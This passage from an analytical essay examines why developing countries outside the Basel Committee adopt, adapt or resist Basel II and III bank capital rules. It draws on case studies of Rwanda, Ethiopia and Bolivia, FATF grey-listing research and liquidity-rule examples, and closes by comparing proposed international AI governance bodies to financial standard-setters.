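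This is evidence about what politicians expected, and those expectations explain their decision whether or not investors then brought in more money. A sensible investor might discount the signal, because a government can easily publish a rule and then not enforce it.

### Foreign banks already in the country

Foreign banks could plausibly have been the strongest advocates of Basel standards, because a subsidiary of a British or French bank belongs to a group that already applies them, while its local competitors would have to hire staff and buy software. By 2007 foreign banks had more than half of the market in 63 developing countries, so they could have been a powerful lobby.

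Jones and her co-authors found that, contrary to their expectations, foreign banks did not campaign for countries to adopt the standards. The banks sometimes helped local banks and regulators with the technical work once a country had decided to adopt them. A senior official at a large pan-African bank told Jones that some even advised regulators against the more complex parts of Basel III. Foreign banks usually adapted to the local market and made money in much the same way as their local rivals, so they had little desire for costly new rules.

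The earlier statistical work is slightly inconsistent about foreign banks. Jones and Zeitz list large foreign banks among the reasons for high adoption in their summary, but the share of assets that foreign banks held made no clear difference in their regressions. In the case studies, several foreign banks in Kenya were somewhat in favour of Basel II and III, and banks in Tanzania became more interested after pressure from their parent companies. Overall, foreign banks are the weakest of the proposed forces.

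### The IMF and the World Bank

The IMF and the World Bank can press a country to adopt the rules through loans, advice and formal reviews. Their main review is the Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP), which they began in 1999 after the Asian crisis. A team visits the country, examines its financial system and often grades its bank supervision against the Core Principles. The review is voluntary for most non-members. But a poor grade can worry investors if the government allows it to be published, and the IMF can make a recommendation from the review a condition of a later loan.

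The West African monetary union is the best example of IMF influence. Its members had small financial sectors with few links to the rest of the world. Even so, their common central bank decided in 2016 to adopt Basel II and III, with strong encouragement from the IMF, and began to apply them in 2018. National governments and domestic banks played little part. The central bank belongs to no single country, which protected it from politicians who might have objected but also made the rules harder to put into practice.

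The effect was smaller in Tanzania. It liberalised its financial sector under IMF and World Bank influence from 1991 to 2008, but did much less to implement Basel standards than it had formally promised. It made them a priority only from 2009, partly because of its commitments to neighbouring countries and a new central bank governor with strong international connections.

The advice has also been inconsistent. In 2011 the IMF, the World Bank and the FSB jointly told countries with weak supervision or few international links to put the Core Principles first and adopt the more advanced capital standards at their own pace. FSAP reviews do not require those standards either. In the 2012 edition of the Core Principles, the Basel Committee wrote that a country could comply without adopting Basel I, II or III, and that assessors should hold a country to one of these only if it had declared that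 it was applying that standard. A country can therefore get a better review by supervising its banks well under simple rules than by declaring that it applies Basel III and implementing it badly.

Te Velde concludes that international financial institutions and global banks exert less direct pressure than people had assumed. This is a problem for Drezner's explanation when it is applied to Basel III. The big powers have little reason to force the standard on Rwanda, since a banking crisis there would hardly affect them. Drezner's argument may work better for the period after the Asian crisis, when the G7 was worried about weak regulation in emerging economies. The World Bank and the IMF did drive Pakistan's adoption of Basel I.

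### Learning and prestige among supervisors

Bank supervisors meet their foreign counterparts at conferences and training courses, and work with them when a bank operates in both countries. If most of their counterparts use Basel standards, they learn how the standards work and may come to believe that a competent supervisor uses them.

Countries also have practical reasons to follow others. A small regulator saves time by starting from an existing text. If a bank fails, officials who followed international practice are harder to blame than officials who invented their own rule. Jones and Zeitz take this last point from the American legal scholar Roberta Romano.

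Bolivia is the most striking example because its left-wing government had unorthodox economic policies and no apparent wish to impress foreign investors. But its regulators belonged to international networks, and they wrote much of Basel II and parts of Basel III into the draft of a financial services law, which Bolivia passed in 2013. Politicians then added powers for the state to intervene in lending. The law therefore required the regulator to follow Basel methods while the government steered credit in ways those methods discourage.

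Learning and prestige are difficult to tell apart as motives. If a method works badly but remains fashionable, a supervisor who is learning should drop it, while one who wants prestige should keep it. After 2010, non-members stopped adopting rules that let banks use their own risk models, and Jones and Zeitz suggest this may be because such models were criticised after the 2008 crisis. That looks like learning, though the models had also become less fashionable.

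Countries that adopted parts of Basel II tended to be geographically close to Committee members, and many of the adopters in sub-Saharan Africa were near South Africa. Supervisors in neighbouring countries talk to each other, which could explain the pattern, but their countries also trade and share banks, so market access could explain it equally well.

### Rwanda and Ethiopia

Rwanda and Ethiopia responded to Basel II and III in opposite ways for several years, even though both are poor East African countries whose governments wanted to direct economic development themselves. That aim should have made both wary of rules that leave lending to the market.

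Rwanda adopted Basel I in 1998 and then showed little interest in going further until 2015, when the government committed to adopting Basel II and III quickly. Pritish Behuria, who wrote the book's chapter on Rwanda, finds this puzzling because the financial sector was still largely underdeveloped. He gives three motives: reducing financial risk, aligning Rwanda's rules with those of its neighbours in the East African Community, and building an economy based on services, with the capital, Kigali, as a financial hub. By January 2019 Rwanda had ten of the 18 components in place.

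The IMF became more visible in 2020, when it assessed Rwanda against the Core Principles. The government used the results to identify weaknesses in its 2017 banking law, then proposed amendments that would also regulate branches of foreign banks and allow private banking for wealthy customers. One aim, allAfrica reported, was to "provide a smooth environment for foreign investors". By then, both the IMF's review and the government's own strategy gave Rwanda reasons to change the law.

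Other governments in the region did not all follow. According to Behuria's *The political economy of central bank effectiveness*, Zambia rejected Basel standards while Rwanda became one of Africa's keenest adopters.

Ethiopia nationalised its banks in the 1970s, and when it allowed private banks again in 1994, it kept foreign ones out. From 2011 to 2019, private banks had to put an amount equal to 27% of their new lending into low-interest central bank bills. The bills helped to pay for the government's development projects, but an investor would have seen the requirement as a sign of political interference.

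Weis writes in *Ethiopia* that Ethiopian supervisors had plenty of exposure to Basel standards through donors and the IMF but little use for Basel II or III. Ethiopia's banks were less international than those in any other case studied, and its leaders strongly preferred to keep political control over finance. In January 2019, Ethiopia still had none of the 18 components of Basel II and III in place.

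Then the government's strategy changed. In July 2024 Ethiopia agreed a $3.4 billion loan programme with the IMF and let its currency float, and that December its parliament voted to admit foreign banks. In November 2025 the central bank issued a capital directive based on Basel II and III. The directive requires common equity of 7% of risk-weighted assets and total capital of 11%, against Basel III minimums of 4.5% and 8% before buffers. The lawyer Hassen Mama Muse writes in allAfrica's *Ethiopia's Banking Sector Transition to Basel II and III* that banks had to start reporting under the new rules for the first quarter of 2026 and must comply fully by 31 December 2026. Muse, who is critical of the directive, says policymakers see the standards as a mark of maturity.

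The order of events supports Jones's explanation. Ethiopia did not adopt the standards while it wanted to control credit and keep foreign banks out, but it adopted them soon after it decided to let foreign banks in. However, the IMF loan came at the same time, so we cannot tell from this case whether the government would have adopted the standards without the loan.

### The choice as an inequality

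A government's decision can be written as an inequality. It should adopt a standard when

A + R + P > C + F

where A is the gain in access to foreign markets, R is the gain in reputation, P is the pressure it avoids, C is the cost of compliance and F is the value of the policy freedom it gives up. Ethiopia's bill requirement is an example of F, because a government that adopts market-based rules will find such a policy harder to defend.

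Most of these terms depend on how many other countries have adopted the standard. Suppose that ten foreign partners matter to a country, and that n of them have adopted it. The following numbers are invented and are in millions of dollars a year. Access is worth 4 for each partner that has adopted. Reputation is worth 2 for each, because investors notice a missing standard more when it is common. Avoided pressure is worth 5. Compliance costs 30, minus 1 for each partner that has adopted, because the country can copy their rules and hire people they have trained. Lost policy freedom costs 15.

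| Partners that have adopted | A + R + P | C + F | Adopt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 + 4 + 5 = 17 | 28 + 15 = 43 | No |
| 5 | 20 + 10 + 5 = 35 | 25 + 15 = 40 | No |
| 6 | 24 + 12 + 5 = 41 | 24 + 15 = 39 | Yes |
| 8 | 32 + 16 + 5 = 53 | 22 + 15 = 37 | Yes |

The country adopts the standard once its sixth partner does, although the standard is no better than before. Its adoption then counts toward its neighbours' decisions. A government that relies heavily on directed credit, and so values its policy freedom at 35 instead of 15, will wait until nine partners have adopted.

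Temporary pressure can also have a lasting effect. Suppose five partners have adopted the standard, and a lender makes adoption a condition of a loan, which raises P from 5 to 11. The left side is now 41 and the right side 40, so the country adopts. If this persuades a sixth partner to adopt, the country will want to keep the standard after repaying the loan, because with six partners the ordinary pressure of 5 is enough.

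There is some evidence for effects of this kind. Jones reports that in later statistical work, she and Zeitz found that links between countries help explain which ones adopt Basel standards. The inequality would also predict the rise from three cases to ten between 2015 and 2019, although countries may simply have needed time to carry out existing plans.

The inequality treats a government as a single decision-maker. In practice, politicians may get most of the gain in reputation while banks pay most of the compliance cost, and supervisors may value the respect of their peers more than either. Ghana's two main parties would have assigned very different values to F. Mock compliance is attractive because it offers some of the gains on the left side of the inequality without most of the costs on the right.

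### The FATF's harder method

P is usually small for Basel standards. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a limited-membership body that sets standards on money laundering and terrorist financing, has made P large for its own standards.

The FATF, which the G7 set up in 1989, has about 40 members. Nine regional bodies, such as the Caribbean Financial Action Task Force, commit their own members to its standards, which brings the total to more than 200 jurisdictions. All of them go through mutual evaluations, in which officials from other countries check their laws and how well those laws work. The latest round began in late 2025, will last nearly six years and puts more weight on results. A country that does badly usually has about a year to improve before the FATF decides whether to list it publicly.

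The FATF keeps two lists. The "grey list" names countries that have agreed to fix serious weaknesses under closer monitoring. The "black list" names high-risk countries that are not cooperating, and the FATF calls on other governments to require extra checks on business with them or take countermeasures. In February 2021 there were 19 countries on the grey list and two, Iran and North Korea, on the black list. Members can be listed too. The FATF grey-listed Turkey in 2021 and South Africa in 2023.

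Grey-listing works because banks and investors react to it, even though it carries no formal sanction. A London bank with customers in a grey-listed country must spend more on checking them and risks a fine if it makes a mistake, so it may close their accounts.

Kida and Paetzold (2021), in the IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated how much grey-listing reduces capital inflows, using quarterly data on emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. They had 2,842 possible control variables because many things affect capital flows, from American interest rates to a country's credit rating. To choose among them, they used lasso, a machine-learning method that keeps only the variables that most improve the fit. They applied it once to find variables that predict capital inflows and once to find those that predict grey-listing, then included both sets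 as controls in an ordinary regression.

One study found that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4.6% to 10.5%. Direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows such as bank loans each fell by roughly 3% to 3.5% of GDP. Both flows and GDP are measured quarterly, so a country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, would lose an estimated $1.9 billion a quarter around the time of listing.

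This is a very large effect, and there are reasons to be careful with it. Only 28 of the 81 countries in the final sample had ever been on the list, and grey-listing episodes made up about 0.7% of the observations. The estimate covers three quarters on either side of the announcement, and falls to 4.8% when the window is narrowed to one quarter on either side. Earlier studies had mixed results, and several found little or no effect.

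A more recent estimate is much lower. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, found that inflows fall by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million a quarter in the example above. The paper tried to separate the effect of the formal listing from changes that banks had already made during the evaluation, which may explain part of the difference. It also found that countries recover only 40% to 70% of the loss after leaving the list, probably because rebuilding relationships with foreign banks takes time and money. Countries therefore have a strong reason to avoid being listed, but a weaker reason to reform quickly once they are.

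Even the lower estimate is large enough to concern a finance minister. Nobody publishes a comparable list of countries that lack Basel III. This contrast is much as Simmons predicted, since countries have their own reasons to copy capital rules but need more pressure to stop accepting profitable dirty money. However, Lagarda and Verastegui note that their results concern financial flows and do not show that listing reduces money laundering.

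### The FSB's list of uncooperative jurisdictions

The FSB has tried a milder version of this method. At the G20's request, it began an initiative in March 2010 to identify jurisdictions that did not cooperate with foreign supervisors. It selected about 60 jurisdictions, including non-members, for their financial importance and checked whether their authorities shared information about banks, insurers and securities firms as international standards require. It started with private talks and offers of help, and kept public naming and tougher measures in reserve.

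In November 2011 the FSB published the results and named two jurisdictions as non-cooperative: Libya, which was just emerging from a civil war, and Venezuela. The list may have been short because the threat worked on the others, but the G20 was also campaigning against tax havens at the time, which gave many small financial centres another reason to cooperate.

In this initiative, the FSB went further than usual, because it judged countries without a seat in the Plenary by standards they had not agreed to there. But the initiative covered only cooperation and information exchange, so a country could have passed while still using Basel I or having no Basel rules at all.

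### Is this free consent?

Jones writes that regulators in poor countries cannot simply ignore Basel standards, even unsuitable ones, without serious risk to their reputation. The Global Solutions Initiative paper on the same research likewise finds that concern about reputation and competition leads regulators to adopt standards that do not suit their countries. Defenders of the club model can say that non-members who adopt the standards must have agreed to them, because nobody forces them to do so. Critics reply that an agreement means little if refusing would be too damaging.

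A country may be better off adopting a standard once its partners have, and still wish that nobody had adopted it. In the invented example, when six partners have adopted, the country gains 41 by adopting and pays 39. Suppose that 30 of the 41 is business it already had and would now lose by staying out. Refusing would leave it 30 worse off than before its partners adopted. Adopting would leave it 28 worse off, because it would pay 39 and gain only 11 in new business. Its decision to adopt therefore shows that it wanted to avoid being left out, but not that it approved of the rule or of the people who wrote it.

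Foreign pressure to adopt the Basel standards is often modest, and governments have responded to it very differently. Ethiopia went without Basel II and III for years and still received money from donors and the IMF. Kenya and Tanzania adopted the parts they wanted. In Ghana and Bolivia, local politicians and regulators used the standards for their own purposes, and it would be condescending to describe them as victims of foreign pressure. Every country, including the Committee's members, makes choices under conditions that others have shaped.

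This reply is fairly convincing as a defence of the decision to adopt Basel standards. It is much less convincing for the FATF's standards, because the FATF publicly lists countries and can call for measures against them. Even when a country freely adopts a rule, it does not consent to having no vote on the next one. Rwanda may have been right to adopt Basel III as it stood in 2015, but it did not agree to whatever the Committee might decide later.

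## Do the rules suit the countries that did not write them?

Basel III's aim suits developing countries better than its methods do. Their banks need plenty of high-quality capital, arguably more than banks in rich countries do, because their economies are more volatile. But the methods for calculating how much capital a bank needs often depend on credit ratings, long records of defaults and specialised supervisors, which many of these countries lack. Studies have found only modest harm to lending, but most of the data come from countries that helped write the rules.

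### Rules for very large banks

The Committee's monitoring shows that it has large, internationally active banks in mind. The latest results, in BIS's *Basel III liquidity indicators increase slightly while risk-based capital and leverage ratios* (2026), cover 150 banks. Of these, 101 are internationally active and have more than €3 billion of Tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' money. A bank with €3 billion of capital and a capital ratio of 10% has €30 billion of risk-weighted assets, more than Rwanda's annual GDP.

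The fullest account of the mismatch is *Making Basel III Work for Emerging Markets and Developing Economies* (Beck and Rojas-Suarez, 2019), the report of a task force at the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington. The task force included a deputy governor of Uganda's central bank and former governors from Botswana and Chile. The report describes economies where foreign money can stop arriving suddenly and a fall in one commodity price can hurt most borrowers at once. In these economies, banks provide most of the finance, market data are scarce, and regulators are short of staff and authority.

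Credit ratings are an example of the mismatch. Under Basel II's standard method, a loan to a company with a top rating has a risk weight of 20%, while a loan to an unrated company normally has one of 100%. In a country where hardly any company has a rating, loans to a sound exporter and a struggling one both get 100%, just as they did under Basel I. The regulator has to write and enforce a longer rule that produces nearly the same risk weights as the old one.

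Banks that use their own risk models need data on past defaults, and small banks have had few defaults. Suppose a bank has 200 business borrowers, and each has a 1% chance of defaulting in any year. Over five years, the minimum history that Basel II requires for this estimate, the bank should expect about ten defaults. By chance alone it could easily see as few as four or as many as 17, so its estimate of the annual risk could be from 0.4% to 1.7%. The true uncertainty is larger, because companies tend to default together in a recession. A supervisor who has to approve the model can't estimate the risk much more accurately from the same data.

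Basel III also covers some risks that small banks hardly have, such as losses on derivatives, and has gaps where their risks are large. Te Velde lists foreign-currency lending as one risk the rules may miss. If a shopkeeper who earns local currency borrows in dollars and the local currency loses half its value, the debt doubles relative to the shop's income. The final Basel III standards partly deal with this by raising the risk weight on such loans to individuals by half, up to 150%, but have no similar increase for ordinary loans to companies. Beck and Rojas-Suarez suggest that countries may need cruder tools, such as limits on foreign-currency loans or on lending to a single industry.

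For most poorer countries, the main drawback of Basel II and III is their complexity. These countries already have minimum capital requirements above the Basel III level, according to the Global Solutions Initiative paper, so the standards seldom force their banks to hold much more capital. But banks and supervisors have to buy systems and train staff, and banks can then hire the trained supervisors away at higher salaries. The supervisors who remain also have less time for other work, such as checking whether banks have reported their bad loans.

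### The liquidity coverage ratio at a small bank

The liquidity coverage ratio, which tests whether a bank could survive 30 days of stress, shows what this complexity involves. The formula looks simple:

liquid assets ÷ (cash outflows − cash inflows over 30 days) ≥ 100%

The hard part is estimating the flows. The Basel text assigns each type of deposit a rate, which is the share that customers are assumed to withdraw. The table applies some of the main rates to an invented bank.

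| Item | Amount | Rate | Expected flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured deposits of established household customers | $400m | 5% | $20m out |
| Other household deposits | $200m | 10% | $20m out |
| Uninsured company deposits | $200m | 40% | $80m out |
| Deposits from other financial firms | $50m | 100% | $50m out |
| Loan repayments due within 30 days | $80m | 50% | $40m in |
| **Net outflow** | | | **$130m** |

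The bank has $130 million of cash and government bills, so its ratio is 100%. To calculate the ratio, it had to know which deposits are insured, which customers have an established relationship with it, and when each loan payment is due. If its computer system cannot identify the insured deposits, it has to apply the 10% rate to all household deposits. The net outflow then rises to $150 million and the ratio falls to 87%, although the bank's finances have not changed.

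The supervisor has to decide which deposits count as stable and which assets as liquid, then check a report from every bank at least once a month. In a crisis it may want the reports weekly or daily. It also has to judge whether banks could sell their government bills in a market with few buyers.

Even a correct calculation can mislead if the assumed withdrawal rates don't fit the country. Suppose one mining company holds half of the bank's company deposits. When the price of copper collapses, it withdraws its entire $100 million to pay its bills, while other companies withdraw 40% of theirs as expected. The net outflow is now $190 million, and the bank is $60 million short despite its perfect score. Other banks in the country probably have customers who depend on copper too, so they will be trying to sell the same government bills at the same time.

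Beck and Rojas-Suarez propose that banks keep part of their required liquid assets with a central custodian, such as the central bank, and earn interest on them. The authorities could then see how much cash the whole system has and publish the total to reassure depositors. Where much of the banking is in dollars, part of this reserve might also have to be in dollars.

They also say that simpler liquidity ratios may be better where banks lack the data. A rule that liquid assets must equal 20% of deposits would require the invented bank to hold $170 million, and a supervisor could check this from the balance sheet. The bank would still be $20 million short when the mine withdrew its money, but the shortfall would be smaller than under the more sophisticated rule. But a bank with only small, insured deposits would have to hold far more liquid assets than it needs, leaving it less to lend.

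### Effects without adoption

Basel III has some effect even on countries that reject it, because the foreign banks that lend to them follow the rules at home. Global banks' lending to developing economies fell sharply after the 2008 crisis. American banks' lending to other advanced economies has recovered since 2014, but their lending to developing economies has not. Bond investors and banks from other developing countries have filled only part of the gap.

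Beck and Rojas-Suarez think Basel III may have contributed to the fall but reach no definite conclusion. The difference in American lending fits this view, since higher capital requirements make risky loans more expensive for a bank than safe ones. But banks also had other reasons to withdraw from poorer countries, including the money-laundering fines that led them to close correspondent accounts. More detailed data would help separate these causes, and the task force asked regulators in rich countries to publish each bank's foreign lending, as the United States does.

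Foreign banks' local subsidiaries are affected more directly. Most developing countries give their own government's local-currency bonds a risk weight of zero, so a domestic bank with $100 million of these bonds needs no risk-based capital for them. If a global bank's subsidiary holds the same bonds, the parent's supervisor applies its own rules to the whole group and may treat the bonds as risky. With a risk weight of 100% and a minimum capital ratio of 8%, the group needs $8 million of capital for the $100 million of bonds. The subsidiary then has a reason to buy fewer bonds or ask for a higher interest rate, and the government pays more to borrow.

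The government cannot solve this problem by changing its own bank rules. The task force suggested that supervisors in the parent banks' countries accept the local risk weight for countries that pass agreed economic tests. Those supervisors would have to consent, and most of their countries are on the Basel Committee.

### Infrastructure and small businesses

The most common complaint about Basel III in developing countries is that it discourages loans for roads and power plants. This is plausible because new infrastructure is risky and takes many years to pay for itself, and the liquidity rules make it more expensive for banks to fund long loans with short-term money. Another rule limits a bank's exposure to one borrower to 25% of its Tier 1 capital, so a bank with $40 million of Tier 1 capital can lend a power company no more than $10 million.

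Songwe, Frazer and Henry (2025), in *Unlocking banking rules to finance emerging market infra*, accept that Basel III helped prevent another crisis like that of 2008 but argue that its risk models overstate the risk of infrastructure in developing economies. After the crisis, infrastructure finance recovered quickly in rich countries but stalled in developing ones. Beck and Rojas-Suarez could not say whether Basel III was responsible, and found that practitioners and regulators disagreed widely about its effect.

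The FSB examined the question in its *Evaluation of the effects of financial regulatory reforms on infrastructure finance* (2018), and did the same for small businesses a year later. Both evaluations compared banks that the reforms affected strongly with banks they affected less. In a hypothetical example, lending growth falls from 8% to 4% at strongly affected banks after a reform, and from 8% to 6% at the others. The method attributes only the additional two-percentage-point fall to the reform, because the economy presumably slowed for everyone.

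The FSB concluded that the reforms affected infrastructure finance much less than economic conditions and government policy did. It found no significant reduction in the amount of finance or increase in its cost, though the largest global banks shortened the average length of their infrastructure loans. It also found no general harm to small-business finance. In some countries, the banks that started with the least capital slowed their lending to small firms or tightened the terms, but these effects were mostly temporary.

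These results are reassuring for FSB members, but much less so for Tanzania or Bolivia. The detailed lending data came mainly from members, whose small firms often have several banks to choose from. The evaluations covered the earlier parts of Basel III, because most countries had not yet applied the December 2017 package. The method can also miss an effect that affects all banks equally, which is a serious problem in a country where a few similar banks do most of the lending. Beck and Rojas-Suarez asked the FSB to extend its evaluations to more countries, with help from the World Bank or the IMF.

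### The case for more capital

Even so, poorer countries would not necessarily be better off if their banks held less capital. More capital makes loans somewhat more expensive but makes crises rarer and less costly, and regulators usually decide how much is enough by comparing these effects. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* uses this comparison to set its benchmark for British banks at Tier 1 capital of about 13% of risk-weighted assets.

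Suppose extra capital would reduce a country's chance of a banking crisis from 4% to 3% a year, and a crisis would cost 20% of annual GDP. The expected gain is 0.2% of GDP a year, so the extra capital is worthwhile unless it reduces lending enough to cost the economy more than that. In a poor country, both the gain from extra capital and the loss from reduced lending are likely to be larger. Crises are a bigger danger because the economy is more volatile, and a government that can borrow only in dollars may be unable to rescue its banks. But each additional loan is also worth more, because fewer people and firms have access to credit.

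Chile offers some recent evidence that banks can build up capital without restricting loans. Its central bank is raising the countercyclical buffer, the capital that banks add in good times, from 0.5% to 1% of risk-weighted assets by about May 2028. In November 2026 the central bank reported no evidence that bank capital was restricting credit, according to The Rio Times' *Chile Keeps Bank Safety Cushion Plan at 1%* (2026). However, Chile is much richer than most non-members, and its banks were making unusually high profits at the time.

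Even a country with a high minimum capital ratio can benefit from Basel III's stricter definition of capital. A bank reporting a 12% ratio may be weaker than one reporting 9% if part of its capital could not absorb losses in a crisis. *From Basel I to Basel III*, an IMF working paper by Ferreira, Jenkinson and Wilson (2019), similarly argues that developing countries can strengthen their financial systems with the main elements of the reforms, but may need to adapt them to the size and sophistication of their banks.

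Beck and Rojas-Suarez are more doubtful about very high minimum capital requirements, which they think regulators often set to signal quality to outsiders. They would prefer regulators to estimate the risk of each type of loan from local records of loans and defaults. That would make the requirements more accurate, but only countries with good credit registries and skilled supervisors could do it.

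### The Core Principles

The Committee does have a standard that suits countries with simple banking systems. The Core Principles, which it last revised in April 2024, set out 29 requirements for good supervision in any country. A country can meet them with simple capital rules, but its supervisor must be willing to enforce those rules. Thirteen of the requirements concern the supervisor itself, such as its independence and its power to make a bank correct problems. The other 16 concern banks, including how they recognise bad loans and how much they lend to their owners.

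Non-members helped draft the first version of the Core Principles in 1997 and have helped revise them since. The group the Committee used for the 2012 revision included the IMF, the World Bank, the Islamic Financial Services Board and, through the Basel Consultative Group, supervisors from outside the Committee. The task force for the 2024 revision also included both members and non-members. The Committee then invited public comment for three months in 2023, and the worldwide conference of bank supervisors endorsed the result. The Committee approved the final text, and non-members had no vote on it.

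In 2011 the FSB, the IMF and the World Bank advised putting the Core Principles first. This makes technical sense, because a sophisticated capital ratio is worthless if nobody checks the loans behind it. But as the Global Solutions Initiative paper argues, regulators who follow this advice have no comparable way to show investors and foreign supervisors that their banks are sound.

The Center for Global Development's *Making Basel III Work for EMDEs (Brief)* recommends making the Core Principles the main sign of good regulation. The IMF or the World Bank would assess every country regularly. Many small countries now go years without an assessment, and a government can keep a bad one private. Investors would learn more from regular grades than from an announcement that a country had adopted Basel III. But many developing countries fall well short on key principles, and their governments may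 prefer a standard they can satisfy on paper.

### How countries lighten the rules

Proportionality can mean exempting small banks from a rule, giving them a simpler version of it or changing the numbers in it. Switzerland, a Committee member, has offered a simpler version since 2020. Small, sound banks there can apply to skip calculating risk-weighted assets if their capital is at least 8% of their total assets and they have more liquid assets than the normal minimum.

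A Swiss bank with SFr 100 million of business loans at a 100% risk weight and SFr 50 million of government bonds at 0% would need SFr 8 million of capital under the basic risk-weighted minimum of 8%. Under the simpler rule, it would need 8% of the full SFr 150 million, or SFr 12 million. The bank would have less work to do but would hold more capital, so depositors would be at least as safe, and the supervisor would have fewer calculations to check.

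Regulators in the Philippines, a non-member, adjusted the risk weights for loans to small and medium-sized businesses so that banks would have less reason to abandon these customers in favour of large companies. The Global Solutions Initiative paper presents this as a good example of fitting the rules to local conditions. A bank with thousands of small loans may well be safer than one with a few large ones, since one default does it little damage.

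The Committee included a simplified method for credit risk in Basel II with developing countries in mind, but did not update it for Basel III, even though developing countries kept complaining about complexity in consultations. A task force it set up in 2012 to look for simpler rules also paid no attention to their difficulties, according to the same paper. When the Committee later proposed a simpler method for market risk, representatives of developing countries still found it too complex.

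In 2022 the Basel Committee and the Basel Consultative Group published further guidance, *High-level considerations on proportionality*. It is meant to help authorities decide which banks should have simpler rules and how to design those rules without making the banks less safe. The guidance is voluntary and does not offer a ready-made version of Basel III for small countries, so the regulators with the fewest staff still have to do most of the adapting.

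In November 2026 the Committee discussed a stocktake of how its members apply proportionality, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports. The stocktake covered only Pillar 2, in which supervisors review each bank individually. It looked at banks' own assessments of how much capital they need, supervisors' reviews, and the extra capital supervisors can require. A supervisor might, for example, accept a shorter assessment from a small bank or review it less often. Non-members could learn from such practices, but the stocktake covered only members and left out the basic capital and liquidity rules, where non-members have made most of their changes.

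### Adaptation or dilution?

A government can also use proportionality as an excuse to give its banks weaker rules. The European Union, like the Philippines, discounts the capital that banks must hold against small-business loans. In 2014 it began to multiply the requirement for many of these loans by 0.7619, which reduces the capital for a €1 million loan from €80,000 to about €61,000 at a 100% risk weight. Beck and Rojas-Suarez write that such discounts do little for lending at best and make banks more fragile at worst. They would rather governments guaranteed part of the loans.

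This criticism could apply to the Philippines too. If the lower weights match banks' actual losses on small loans, they make the rule more accurate. If they are meant simply to encourage lending, they weaken the banks' ability to absorb losses. The two policies can look identical in the rulebook, but comparing the weights with data on defaults would distinguish them.

Committee members face the same temptation. The American proposals of March 2026 would apply the final Basel III standards to the largest banks and a revised, simpler method to the others, according to Mondaq's *Capital Recalibration*. They would also reduce banks' common equity requirements on average. The Bank of England likewise wants a simpler and "more proportionate" framework, and has lowered its benchmark from 14% to 13%. Such reductions are not necessarily mistakes, since some American and British requirements exceed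 the Basel minimums. But when a country simplifies its rules and lowers its requirements at the same time, it is harder to see what it has given up. The Swiss rule avoids this problem because banks must hold more capital to qualify for simpler requirements.

Beck and Rojas-Suarez also worry that if every country adapts the rules differently, a host supervisor could no longer infer much about a foreign bank from its home country's adoption of Basel III. They recommend that regulators in each region agree on a common set of simpler rules, including which Basel methods to use and how to modify them. Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda, for example, could share the work and still compare one another's banks, and each would have a say in the text.

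Regional rules would also let neighbours check one another. Non-members do not go through the Committee's peer reviews, so if one quietly weakens a rule today, others may discover it only when a bank fails. But neighbours may all want to be lenient, especially if they want more credit for the same industries. An outside assessment against the Core Principles would therefore still be useful, provided the governments agreed to publish it.

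## Which AI bodies and proposals resemble this arrangement?

No AI body yet works like the Basel Committee, whose members agree on a detailed standard, put it into their own law and let their peers check the result. Researchers and technology executives have proposed such bodies since 2023, often modeled on financial ones. The bodies that governments have set up compare test methods, collect reports from companies or discuss the science. The main binding rules for developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, come from the European Union and individual American states.

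### Proposals that borrow from finance

The proposal closest to the FSB in name is the "Geotechnology Stability Board". Ian Bremmer, head of the political consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, suggested it in *The AI Power Paradox* (Foreign Affairs, 2023). They borrowed the idea of monitoring the whole system as well as each firm in it. National regulators and standard-setters would support the board, which would try to keep an AI crisis in one country from spreading to others. It would also treat the largest technology companies as systemically important, much as the FSB treats the largest banks.

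The FSB's list of banks matters because national laws require the banks on it to hold extra capital. When Bremmer and Suleyman wrote, no country had a comparable law for AI developers, so a list of systemically important developers would have had no direct consequences. They wanted their proposed board to work directly with technology companies, whereas banks can lobby the FSB and answer its consultations but have no seats in its Plenary.

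*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sets out a more detailed plan. It describes four possible institutions, including an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would write safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor whether they did. The FATF, the anti-money-laundering body, is one of the precedents for this organisation. The paper's eleven authors included employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the companies it would affect. A government with few AI experts could start from the organisation's standards, just as small bank supervisors can start from Basel's.

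The least intrusive form of monitoring would have countries report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. Mutual evaluations like the FATF's would be more intrusive, and inspections of large data centres, somewhat like those of nuclear sites, would be more intrusive still. Ho and colleagues expected governments to find such inspections harder to agree on.

Ho and colleagues describe the FATF a little too favourably when they write that many countries outside it adopt its standards because they see them as in their own interests. This is true, but one of those interests is staying off the grey list and keeping foreign capital. An AI organisation that copied the FATF's standards and reviews without its list would lack the more persuasive part. Ho and colleagues do suggest some substitutes for the list, such as making access to AI technology or computing power conditional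 on taking part.

They also recognised that a club would make decisions more easily but might struggle to enlist other countries later. They thought a small group of frontier AI states might have to deal with urgent risks first, and that broad membership would matter more when the aim was lasting consensus.

Falling costs make it harder to decide who belongs in such a group. According to estimates that Ho and colleagues cite, the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a developer could match a model that costs $100 million to train today for $10 million in two years and $1 million in four. By then, companies in many countries outside the original group could afford to train a model that the group had considered dangerous. The Basel Committee has an easier task, because the cost of building a bank the size of JPMorgan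 Chase does not fall that fast.

Robert Trager, a co-author of that paper, also led *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), which proposed an international organisation to certify jurisdictions rather than companies. Its models were the FATF and the United Nations agencies for aviation and shipping. The organisation would refuse to certify a country that hosts an AI developer but hardly supervises it. Certified countries would ban imports of products that contain that country's AI, and could also stop selling it advanced chips. Even a careful developer there would lose customers until its government improved, so it would have a reason to lobby for better supervision.

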